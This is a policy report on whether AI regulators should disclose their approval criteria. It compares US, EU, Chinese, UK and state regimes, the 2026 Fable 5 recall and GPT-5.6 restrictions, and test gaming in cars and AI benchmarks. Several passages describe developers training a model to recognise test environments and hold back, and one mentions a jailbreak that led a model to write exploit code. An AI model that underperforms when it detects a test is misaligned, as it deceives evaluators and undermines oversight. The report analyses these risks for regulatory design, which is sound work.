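# How Much Should an AI Safety Regulator Disclose About Its Approval Criteria?

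## What is there to disclose, and to whom?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, and a small number of companies build them. US senators, researchers and some of these companies' chief executives have proposed that a public regulator examine each frontier model before release and have the power to block its release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for such a regulator in the US, collects their statements. The regulator would know much that developers want to know, above all how dangerous a model can be and still be approved, and it would have to decide how much of this to tell them.

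In most writing on AI policy, "disclosure" means that companies reveal information about their systems. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, treats it as one of four tools of AI regulation, along with registration, licensing and auditing. This report is about disclosure by the regulator, both to the companies it judges and to everyone else.

### Testing joined to a veto

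Drug regulation is the usual model. In 1937 the American company S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. The next year Congress required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug.

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, use the term approval regulation for regimes in which the regulator requires a firm to test a product before release and uses the results to decide whether to allow the release. A drug company, for example, tests a molecule on animals, then on healthy people for basic toxicity, then on patients for safety and effect. The regulator follows these trials on roughly the company's schedule, receives a massive file of results and decides whether to approve the drug.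 This combination of required testing and approval leads companies to test more than they otherwise would, because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than they would. And because a company's profits depend on drugs it has yet to submit, it has a lasting interest in the regulator's good opinion.

A reporting duty involves testing but gives the regulator no veto. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers of certain models to report test results to the government, but did not make release depend on the results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some European rules require companies to give their reasons for going ahead with a deployment, though the decision remains theirs. Under liability, which applies later still, the developer releases on its own judgement and pays if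 harm follows and a court holds it responsible. Carpenter and Ezell point out that approval often exists alongside these other tools.

The step from reporting to approval can be small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes regulators that start by receiving the results of companies' safety tests and later decide whether to allow release. If the results fall short, the regulators can ask for more tests, more safeguards or further training, so a refusal will often be temporary.

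A veto is the power to block a release but not to dictate what the developer builds. It can exist in law or only in practice. In July 2026, a White House adviser ruled out formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026), yet the US government reviews models under an unpublished framework that Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls a de facto licensing system.

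### The dilemma

Suppose a regulator worries that a model could break into company networks without human help. It builds forty simulated networks, lets the model attack each one on its own, and counts how many it takes over. Given how well real companies defend themselves this year, the regulator thinks a model that takes over four is about right for release. Four is the regulator's standard. But refusing a model delays useful work, and the developer may go to court. The regulator would therefore rather approve a model that takes over seven than refuse it, and it prefers refusal only at eight or more. Its tolerance is how far above the standard a model can go and still be approved, here three networks. Eight is the threshold, the level of measured risk or capability at which the decision changes from pass to fail.

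The developer chooses what to submit and would rather submit at seven than at four, because the restrictions that lower the count also hinder customers doing legitimate security work.

If the regulator announces that four is right, a developer that understands its tolerance submits at seven. If the regulator announces nothing, the developer guesses. It may submit at ten and lose months to a refusal that one sentence would have prevented, or cut the model back to one and deprive its users of a tool that the regulator would happily have let through. Matsuno (2025), in *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma*, describes the same bind for auditors, bank supervisors and environmental regulators: openness invites gaming, and secrecy wastes expertise. (Matsuno's formal model of auditing suggests a way out, in which the expert says something true but vague.)

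Gaming means using knowledge of the criteria to pass with less safety than the regulator meant to secure. A developer can build a model that only just meets the threshold, so that it really can take over seven networks and no more. Or it can optimise against the test, for example by training the model to recognise the simulated networks and hold back, so that it takes over six of them but would take over far more real ones. Hiding the threshold mainly hinders the first kind of gaming, while hiding the simulated networks mainly hinders the second.

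Volkswagen's emissions fraud is the standard example of optimising against a test. The software in its cars used steering position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect when a car was being tested, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. In *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) think it reasonable to suppose that the company could not have done this so precisely without detailed knowledge of the test procedure. They add that an AI developer would find this easier, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system throughout.

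Building right up to the threshold is more debatable. A developer at seven can argue that it passed and that nobody asked for more. This seems right if the regulator is content with anything below eight, but then the regulator loses nothing by publishing the threshold. The dilemma arises only when the regulator wants four but accepts seven because refusing approval has serious downsides.

Much strategic behaviour is not gaming. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, Cofone and Strandburg (2026) study people subject to automated decisions, such as loan applicants. Their definition of gaming excludes any use of the criteria that makes the applicant more deserving of approval. Similarly, a developer that learns of the network test and responds with monitoring that stops break-ins everywhere has done what the regulator hoped.

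Disclosing criteria can help even when some of them are easy to game. *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (Wang et al., 2020) models a firm that scores people partly on a valuable feature that is hard to improve, and partly on one that is only correlated with quality and is easy to fake. While the rule is secret, better candidates can rely on the second feature to stand out. Once the rule is public, everyone fakes that feature, so it no longer distinguishes candidates, and under some conditions they then put more effort into what the firm values. I would not rely on this result for AI approval, because it requires candidates who compete to stand out from one another, and a regulator that approves every model below a threshold gives developers little reason to do so.

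### The layers

In practice, the regulator could disclose at least six things, and it can treat each differently. The discussion so far has assumed there was only one.

**Coverage.** The regulator needs a rule for which models require approval. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, recommend training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, as a first filter because it is easy to measure and to forecast early, though it is a very imperfect proxy for risk. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. This rule more or less has to be public, since developers need it to know whether they must apply for approval. A developer could still train just below the threshold, which is one reason to let the regulator call in models that come close.

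**Risks.** The remaining layers concern the approval criteria, meaning everything that decides whether a model passes, including the evidence a developer must supply. In the invented case, the risk is that a model could break into company networks unaided. *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2019) gives three questions for judging whether applicants could game a disclosure: how closely the measure tracks what matters, how easily the applicant can alter what is measured, and whether altering it leads to a wrong decision. By this test, naming the risk leaves little room for gaming. A developer that knows only that intrusion counts can do little except make its model worse at intrusion or less willing to attempt it, and then approval is correct. The main drawback is that a list of risks also shows developers which risks will go unexamined.

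The list may also be incomplete because the regulator doesn't know what belongs on it. Drug regulators have decades of data on liver damage and know where to look for most of what can go wrong. Carpenter and Ezell find no comparable indicators for catastrophic risk from AI.

**Methods** include the tools the model gets, the time it has, and what counts as taking over a network. If a developer knows that each attack stops after 24 hours, it can slow the model down so that an attack would take 30 hours to succeed. Secrecy has a drawback here as well. Bucknall and colleagues cite Anthropic, which said after an outside audit of one of its models that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their approach.

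**Test items** are the forty networks themselves. A hidden test set consists of questions or tasks that the evaluator keeps from developers, even if the subject of the test is public. Bucknall and colleagues give two reasons for hiding one: items that leak into training data spoil the measurement, and items about hacking may be dangerous in themselves. In a test of dangerous abilities, a leak can make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model has seen the solutions, or less dangerous if a developer that wants approval trains it to fail on those forty networks and no others. On all three of Cofone and Strandburg's questions, this is the worst layer to publish.

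**Threshold.** Koessler and colleagues would call eight takeovers out of forty a capability threshold. It may be based on a risk threshold, such as a rule that the chance of criminals using the model to cause a given amount of damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They advise companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on capability thresholds, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. A regulator could publish the risk threshold and keep the number eight secret. Other industries publish risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The UK's nuclear regulator calls a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below one in a million.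 In the wide band between them, the number alone doesn't determine whether the risk is acceptable. Companies may still game a risk threshold, since it gives them a reason to produce low estimates.

**Reasons for past decisions.** An explanation of why one model failed can guide every later applicant, but it can also reveal the threshold. Suppose the regulator decides on the count alone and publishes each model's count with its decision. If it approves a model at six and refuses another at eleven, anyone can work out that the lowest failing count is at least seven and at most eleven, and further decisions can narrow the range.

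### Audiences and moments

A regulator can tell the applicant things in confidence that it doesn't tell other developers, and it can tell the public even less. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses reviews that a developer hosts, assumes that evaluators share their full private findings with the developer before they publish, as the evaluation group METR did in its pilots. Public disclosure could range from nothing, not even the fact that a review took place, to a standard rating that allows comparison between companies. Telling the public nothing may make developers more willing to host a review, but that is a much weaker reason for secrecy under approval regulation, where a developer that refuses the test can't release the model.

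Private guidance also puts newcomers at a disadvantage, because a company that applies every few months learns a little from each conversation with the regulator. Telling all developers the same thing removes that disadvantage, but it usually means telling the public too, including hackers who could misuse the details of a hacking test.

The public also has a claim that developers lack, because the regulator works on the public's behalf. Cofone and Strandburg warn that officials as well as companies can cite the risk of gaming to hide poor or biased decisions. They would start by disclosing error rates, which show whether a decision system works but give little help to anyone trying to game it. This approach suits frontier AI less well than loans or hiring, because a regulator would judge only a handful of models each year and an error rate would take a long time to become meaningful.

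The timing of disclosure matters because a developer has fewer options as a project goes on. In the *Certified Safe* plan, the developer consults the regulator informally while the model is still an idea, and they discuss which features and abilities the developer could show to be safe. The developer then needs authorisation to train. During training, the two sides agree on requirements for release and experiments to meet each one, and the regulator decides after the developer has run them. A developer that learns of the network test before training can still change its data and design. Shortly before submission, it can do little more than add safeguards or tune the model to the test. Disclosing the risks early therefore probably improves safety more than disclosing the methods late, which is more useful to a developer that wants to game the test.

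One policy for the invented test, among many possible ones, would look like this:

| Layer | In the invented test | Who learns it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Training compute above 10^26 operations | Everyone | Before training |
| Risks | Unaided intrusion into company networks | Everyone | Before training |
| Methods | Attacks on simulated networks, with a time limit | Everyone, except for the time limit | Before training |
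| Test items | The forty networks | Nobody outside the regulator | Never |
| Threshold | Eight takeovers | Nobody outside the regulator | Not before the decision |
| Reasons | Findings on one model | The applicant in full, the public in summary, without the count | After the decision |

A secret threshold raises the suspicion that the regulator moved it to suit a particular company. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting AI evaluations, asks evaluators to record which audiences received results and when. It also mentions publishing the hash of a private plan, which would be a partial remedy. A hash is a short code computed from a document. It doesn't reveal the text, but any change to the text changes the code. A regulator could publish the hash of its criteria before testing and later open the document to a court or a legislative committee, which could check that the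 threshold had been eight since the hash was published. Developers still would not learn the number.

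## How openly do existing AI regimes state what will pass?

The US government has come closest to vetoing a frontier model on safety grounds, but it has published almost nothing about what would pass. China publishes numerical pass marks, but they cover unlawful and politically sensitive content, not catastrophic risk. The European Union and three US states leave developers to write their own criteria, and the UK tests models but has no power to block them.

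### The American order of June 2026

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. On June 2 President Trump responded with *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies share these assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

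The order also calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether a model in development is covered. The developer can also give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", and can help officials choose those partners. The partners get early access so that they can secure critical infrastructure. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

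The NSA's classified threshold determines which models the government wants to see, not which ones pass. The order contains no pass mark and no list of possible outcomes. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order doesn't define a covered frontier model either. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, the policy consultant De Mooy (2026) adds that nobody has defined when the 30 days start, what would justify an extension, or what happens when they run out. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

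The coverage rule can stay secret and still work because each developer can ask whether its own model is covered. A yes-or-no answer need not reveal the threshold, although a company that asks about several models could narrow it down. US export rules are more open. De Mooy notes that officials have for decades published the thresholds for controlled technology, such as bit lengths for encryption, and classified only their own methods of assessment.

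### How Fable 5 went offline and came back

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners doing defensive security work.

Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

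Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), issued the same day, is the best evidence of what the developer knew. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic found that every other model it tried, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

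Anthropic was therefore judging Fable 5 by how much danger it added to what was already available. It inferred that the government was using a much stricter test, under which one narrow jailbreak was enough to recall a model. No developer can currently prevent every jailbreak, so Anthropic argued that this test would halt nearly all new releases. That inference may be wrong. A senior White House official told Politico, in a remark the Atlantic Council repeats, that the government turned to export controls only after Anthropic had resisted hours of pleas to cooperate. On that account, the company's conduct mattered as well as the model's. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal testing process or agreed threshold. Anthropic didn't know what the government was measuring, whereas the developer in the invented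 network test knows that the regulator is counting takeovers and lacks only the number.

Anthropic found out what would pass by negotiating. In a June 26 letter quoted by Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited "significant progress" and let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. Government researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, found both extraordinarily strong.

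Lutnick's final letter tied the decision to promises by Anthropic, according to DW, citing Reuters. The company would look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would stay with approved US organisations, according to the Atlantic Council. Another developer can't tell from this whether blocking 95% of attempts would have been enough, or whether the classifier mattered more than the promises. The Commerce Department explains many of its export restrictions in the Federal Register, but negotiated this agreement privately.

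Anthropic has since begun drafting its own standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It is a public scale for the severity of jailbreaks, intended partly to let developers and governments discuss them in consistent terms. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same. The scale may be sensible, but Anthropic lost its product for nineteen days and has an obvious interest in a scale that would have prevented that.

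### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI ran into the same problem as Anthropic before releasing its next model, GPT-5.6. In late June, two White House offices cited security concerns and asked it to offer the model only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

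OpenAI agreed, and on June 26 it opened a preview to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, described the partners more mildly, as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said OpenAI did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default. The administration approved a broad launch on July 8.

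GPT-5.6 had met OpenAI's own published criteria, the Preparedness Framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the strongest version found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI concluded that the model was below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. It also acknowledged that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. A reader could look up OpenAI's threshold and test results and still have no way to predict what the government would do. The government has not publicly explained what changed between June 26 and July 8.

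### What the companies know

The White House finished its voluntary AI framework around August 1. Two days later, it would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

The White House told the large developers more. On August 4, representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, went to the White House to review the framework in a closed meeting. Gao (2026), in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the White House confirmed it would give the details to the companies at the meeting but not to the public. Officials had called the framework complete the day before, but participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details.

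Some of the White House vetting plan's contents have become public. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, reported that the plan exempts open models, which anyone can download and modify. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, companies can submit closed models voluntarily, and the government reviews them under agreed security terms. Neither report includes a pass mark.

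The attendees may have learned one, but there is no public evidence that they did. The order allows officials to share the classified assessments, and the seven-page framework could well contain more than has leaked. The framework could also be a procedure for handing over models that leaves the judgement to officials. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's list of the documents it is withholding, which came out in a freedom-of-information suit. The list is consistent with either possibility. It consists of the framework, a draft executive order and 28 messages to AI companies between June and September, which name the partners cleared for early access to a model. A company could learn from these messages whom the government had approved, though not necessarily why. De Mooy put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100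 in early August and found no published rules for choosing them.

Smaller developers know less about the rules. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that the companies that have read them are big, and that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. That omission matters less for now because open models are exempt, although Gao's sources described the exemption as temporary. A new company planning a closed model has more reason to worry, because it would be designing for a review without the information its established competitors have.

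The public has learned very little since. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on September 10. In October, Conner's list of open questions still included which models the framework covers and who has access to it. The government may also be publishing less than before about individual models. De Mooy writes that, days after the June order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's model-testing centre, to stop issuing public reports of its assessments.

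The government's stated grounds for secrecy are national security and confidentiality. It told the requesters on October 30 that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and protections for presidential communications and internal deliberation. It withheld the partners' names because they came from confidential customer lists that the companies had submitted. Bot Mutiny's summary of these grounds does not mention gaming. National security could cover a similar concern, since a foreign attacker who knew the test would also know which abilities it misses. But that is a reason to hide the criteria from the public, not from the developers, which is roughly what the White House has done.

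### In what sense this is a veto

The review gives the government no legal power to refuse a release, so on paper a developer can hear its objections and release anyway. Just Security argues that the order could not have created such a power, because a compulsory permit would need a basis in statute, which the order doesn't invoke, and courts would quickly block a permit that lacked one.

In practice, such a developer would be taking a large risk. The Brennan Center expects that it could face legal and financial backlash, and the June 12 order showed how. Export controls reach only foreign users, but a company that can't tell foreign users from American ones has to withdraw the product entirely. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University, whom Gao quotes, calls the result a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk. The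 Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes it as an involuntary preapproval regime. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licence, even though no single step created one.

This seems right, although two episodes are weak evidence for a system. The first was a recall, since Fable 5 had already been out for three days. In the second, OpenAI agreed to a request and waited less than two weeks, so nobody knows what would have happened if it had refused. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so it is unclear whether a court would have upheld the order. The terms of Fable 5's return go beyond a veto as defined here, because a promise to coordinate on future models gives officials some influence over what the company builds next.

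Publishing the framework would therefore not fully reveal what will pass. The Commerce Department acted under export-control law, and the June order does not change the agencies' existing legal powers, so a model could go through the voluntary review and still be subject to an export order. It is also unclear whose standard a developer has to satisfy. Lutnick signed the June letter. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was the contact for Amazon's complaint, and he was in a dispute with the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, over how to respond to AI, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026). In August the White House had still not put one department or official in charge. There is little sign that the administration has settled on a threshold, so it may not have one to disclose or keep secret.

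### European Union

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission formal power to take a model off the market, but it does not make developers wait for approval. Its public coverage rule presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in *Certified Safe*. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level.

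Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, the Commission, through its AI Office, can request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A request to reduce risk requires a "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk, but the Act sets no numerical limit for how much risk is acceptable.

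Under the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the Commission published in July 2025, developers are asked to fill that gap themselves. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the developer writes its own "risk acceptance criteria", usually measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. The developer must justify the criteria, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable. It sends the full framework and a report on each model to the AI Office, and publishes summaries where needed to assess or reduce the risks.

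A European developer thus knows its exact pass mark, because it wrote it, but doesn't know whether the AI Office considers it strict enough. An official who privately thinks a company's cyber tier is too high can name a better figure, hint at one, or wait and object later, as the regulator could in the network example. The exchange can take place in private, and the Act provides for a "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests any measure.

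The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties and impose fines on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The office has had little time to make decisions that would show how strictly it reads the developers' criteria. The Code is also voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, so Meta must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements.

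### China

China has published the most precise pass marks of any regime discussed here. A company whose public generative AI service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. TC260-003, a technical document from February 2024, explains how to do the assessment and lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination and the infringement of people's rights.

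The developer writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering these risks. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also compiles one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. The second limit prevents a model from passing by refusing everything sensitive. When people check a random sample of at least 4,000 items of training data, at least 96% must be acceptable. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted this approach in November 2025.

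The developer knows the pass marks and also writes the questions, so it could easily make them too soft. The authorities guard against this by running their own unpublished tests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024, in *China deploys censors to create socialist AI*, that officials were putting large batches of questions to companies' models during the review. An employee of one AI company said its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers, guessed at what to change, and passed on the second attempt, after a process that took months.

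That is one anonymous account from an early stage of the regime. If it is typical, a company can use the published figures to prepare its application, but has to guess the questions and pass mark of the test that decides approval. Precision is also easier to achieve for this subject than for catastrophic risk, because anyone can count unacceptable answers once officials have defined them, while there is no way to count the disasters a model would have caused.

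### United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, but it is not a regulator and cannot veto a release. Developers decide whether to release a model, and the institute's access depends largely on their cooperation. Anthropic lists both the institute and the US government among those that tested Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The US government recalled the model three days after its release.

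*AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under the institute's earlier name, says that the institute will keep the details of its methods confidential because revealing them would risk manipulation. Developers have a reason to game the tests even though the institute can't refuse approval, because they can cite a reassuring result to customers and other governments. The institute's findings are worth little if a model has been trained for the test. The institute shares its findings with the developer and publishes some of them, but it sets no pass mark for developers to aim at.

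### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws require developers to disclose information but let them decide whether to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to companies with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a framework explaining, among other things, the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The company may redact trade secrets and material that would endanger security. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which GPT-5.6 satisfied, contains such thresholds.

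New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027 and also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois has passed a similar law and is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). An auditor may find that a company broke its own rules, but none of the three states publishes a threshold for judging whether those rules are too lax.

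The table sets the regimes side by side, using the six layers of disclosure and adding each authority's power over release.

| | US federal government | European Union | China | United Kingdom | California, New York, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Power over release** | None under the voluntary review; a veto in practice through export controls | Can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines; no prior approval | Registration before public launch | None | None; fines for breaking the disclosure rules |
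| **Coverage** | Classified, but a developer can ask about its own model | Public: presumed above 10^25 operations | Public: services that could influence public opinion | By cooperation with developers | Public: mainly compute and revenue |
| **Risks** | Public in outline: advanced cyber capabilities | Public: four named risks in the Code | Public: 31 listed risks | Public in outline | Public: catastrophic risk, defined in law |
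| **Methods** | Classified | Developer chooses, within published requirements | Public for the company's assessment; unpublished for the official test | Details confidential | Developer describes its own |
| **Test items** | Classified | Developer's own; the AI Office can also run evaluations | Developer's own, plus unpublished official questions | Confidential | Developer's own |
| **Threshold** | None published; possibly none fixed | Developer writes it; the AI Office judges whether it is adequate | Public for the company's assessment; unknown for the official test | None | Developer writes and publishes it |
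| **Reasons** | Private negotiation; no public explanation | Developer publishes summaries where needed | Reportedly unclear even to an applicant | Findings go to the developer; some become public | Developer reports on its own decisions |

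## What do developers do when they know the exact threshold?

Suppose the regulator in the network example publishes its threshold, so developers know that a model fails if it takes over eight or more of the forty simulated networks. A developer can respond in four ways. It can make the model safer until it takes over seven, and stop there. It can lower the count without making the model safer. It can change the product so that the rule no longer covers it. Or it can run the test several times and submit the best result.

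A developer needs to know the threshold only if it wants to stop at seven. It needs to know the test to lower the count artificially, and it needs to know which developers the rule covers, which regulators usually publish, to escape the rule. It only needs to know that a lower count is better to pick the best result. Knowing that the threshold is eight makes these three tactics easier, because the developer can tell when it has done enough, but hiding the number would not prevent them.

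### Stopping at the threshold

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models regulation as a menu of licences that only companies with compliant models find worth buying. Such a scheme can keep non-compliant models out and bring compliant ones in, but it does not by itself give a company a reason to improve a model beyond the requirement. A plain threshold has the same limitation, because once a developer expects to pass, further safety work costs money and earns nothing more from the regulator.

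Stopping exactly at the threshold is risky, though, if the test is noisy. The network example has so far treated the number of takeovers as fixed for a given model. Suppose instead that the model has the same chance of taking over each network, independently of the others. A model that averages seven takeovers will then fail about 40% of the time, while one that averages four will fail about 4% of the time. A developer that gets one attempt, and loses months if it fails, has good reason to aim well below seven even though it knows the threshold. It could end up at four, the level the regulator wanted, but only because of the numbers chosen here. The margin shrinks if the test becomes more precise or failing does the developer less harm.

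### Improving the score without the safety

European carmakers faced a precise public test of CO2 emissions, and researchers could later compare its results with emissions on the road. A professional driver ran each car on rollers through a fixed series of speeds, and the fuel consumption determined the car's official CO2 rating. In 2007 the EU announced a limit on the average rating of each carmaker's new cars. No carmaker met the limit at the time, and if they had left their fleets unchanged, they would have faced fines averaging €1,250 per car.

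Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used records from a Dutch fuel-card company to calculate how much fuel cars used on the road. Their data cover 266,000 drivers, mostly in company cars, and 24 million visits to the pump between 2004 and 2015. Cars from 1998 used about 12% more fuel on the road than in the test, and 2014 models used almost 55% more. They estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

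According to media and industry accounts, carmakers removed optional equipment from the test car, taped over its seams, took off the side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. They could also tune the engine to the speeds used in the test. The rules did not expressly forbid submitting a modified car. Carmakers needed to know the test to do all this, but they did not need to know the limit, which they could use only to work out how much they had to gain.

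However, knowing the test was not enough to cause the problem. Carmakers had used it for roughly a decade, for consumer labels and for limits on other pollutants, while the gap stayed between 12% and 20%. The gap grew sharply once fines and taxes depended on the CO2 rating. An AI test that developers treat honestly while it is only informative could likewise become less reliable once a regulator uses it to block releases.

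This study's weak point is that every carmaker came under the policy at once, which left no unregulated group for comparison, so the evidence that the policy caused the rise is its timing. Still, the rise is hard to explain in other ways. Reynaert and Sallee found a rise of between 34 and 46 percentage points even after controlling for various combinations of car model, fuel type, distance each person drove, date and the car's age. It appeared at all ten of the brands with the most data.

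In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, gaming fuel ratings made compliance cheaper and so kept car prices down, which was worth more to buyers than accurate ratings. The gaming also caused about $1.2 billion a year in climate damage across Europe from 2010 to 2014. Customers of a frontier AI company might also have little reason to object to a gamed hacking test, since most victims of an attack would be other people.

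The EU responded with a better test rather than a secret one. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), the latest in a series from the International Council on Clean Transportation, puts the gap under the old test at 4% for cars registered in 2001 and 37% for those registered in 2016. These figures are lower than the Dutch ones but show the same trend. The new test, phased in from 2017, reduced the gap sharply, but the gap has begun to grow again. Excluding plug-in hybrids, it rose from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023, according to data from fuel meters in about eight million cars.

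Plug-in hybrids emit about five times their official value, mainly because the test assumes that people drive on battery power much more than they do. A carmaker can therefore improve its official average by selling more of them, without tampering with the test. Between 2018 and 2023, official emissions from new cars with an engine fell by 16%, but their estimated on-road emissions fell by only 1%. The Commission now has to work out a correction that would tighten a carmaker's future targets if the gap between its cars' official and on-road emissions grows. The correction is possible only because the meters record how cars perform on the road after they pass the test.

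AI developers have faced a similar temptation with public benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that they use to compare models. Benchmarks have no pass mark, and a higher score is better publicity, so they show what developers do when they know the test but have no threshold to aim for. Developers may not intend to game anything, but *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that they adapt their system to a public benchmark whenever they try a change on it and keep the change only if the score goes up.

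*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes tuning a model towards a benchmark from training it on the test questions. To look for tuning, the researchers compared scores on 89 coding tasks with scores on slightly altered versions of the same tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the altered tasks may be harder, so tuning may not explain all of either drop.

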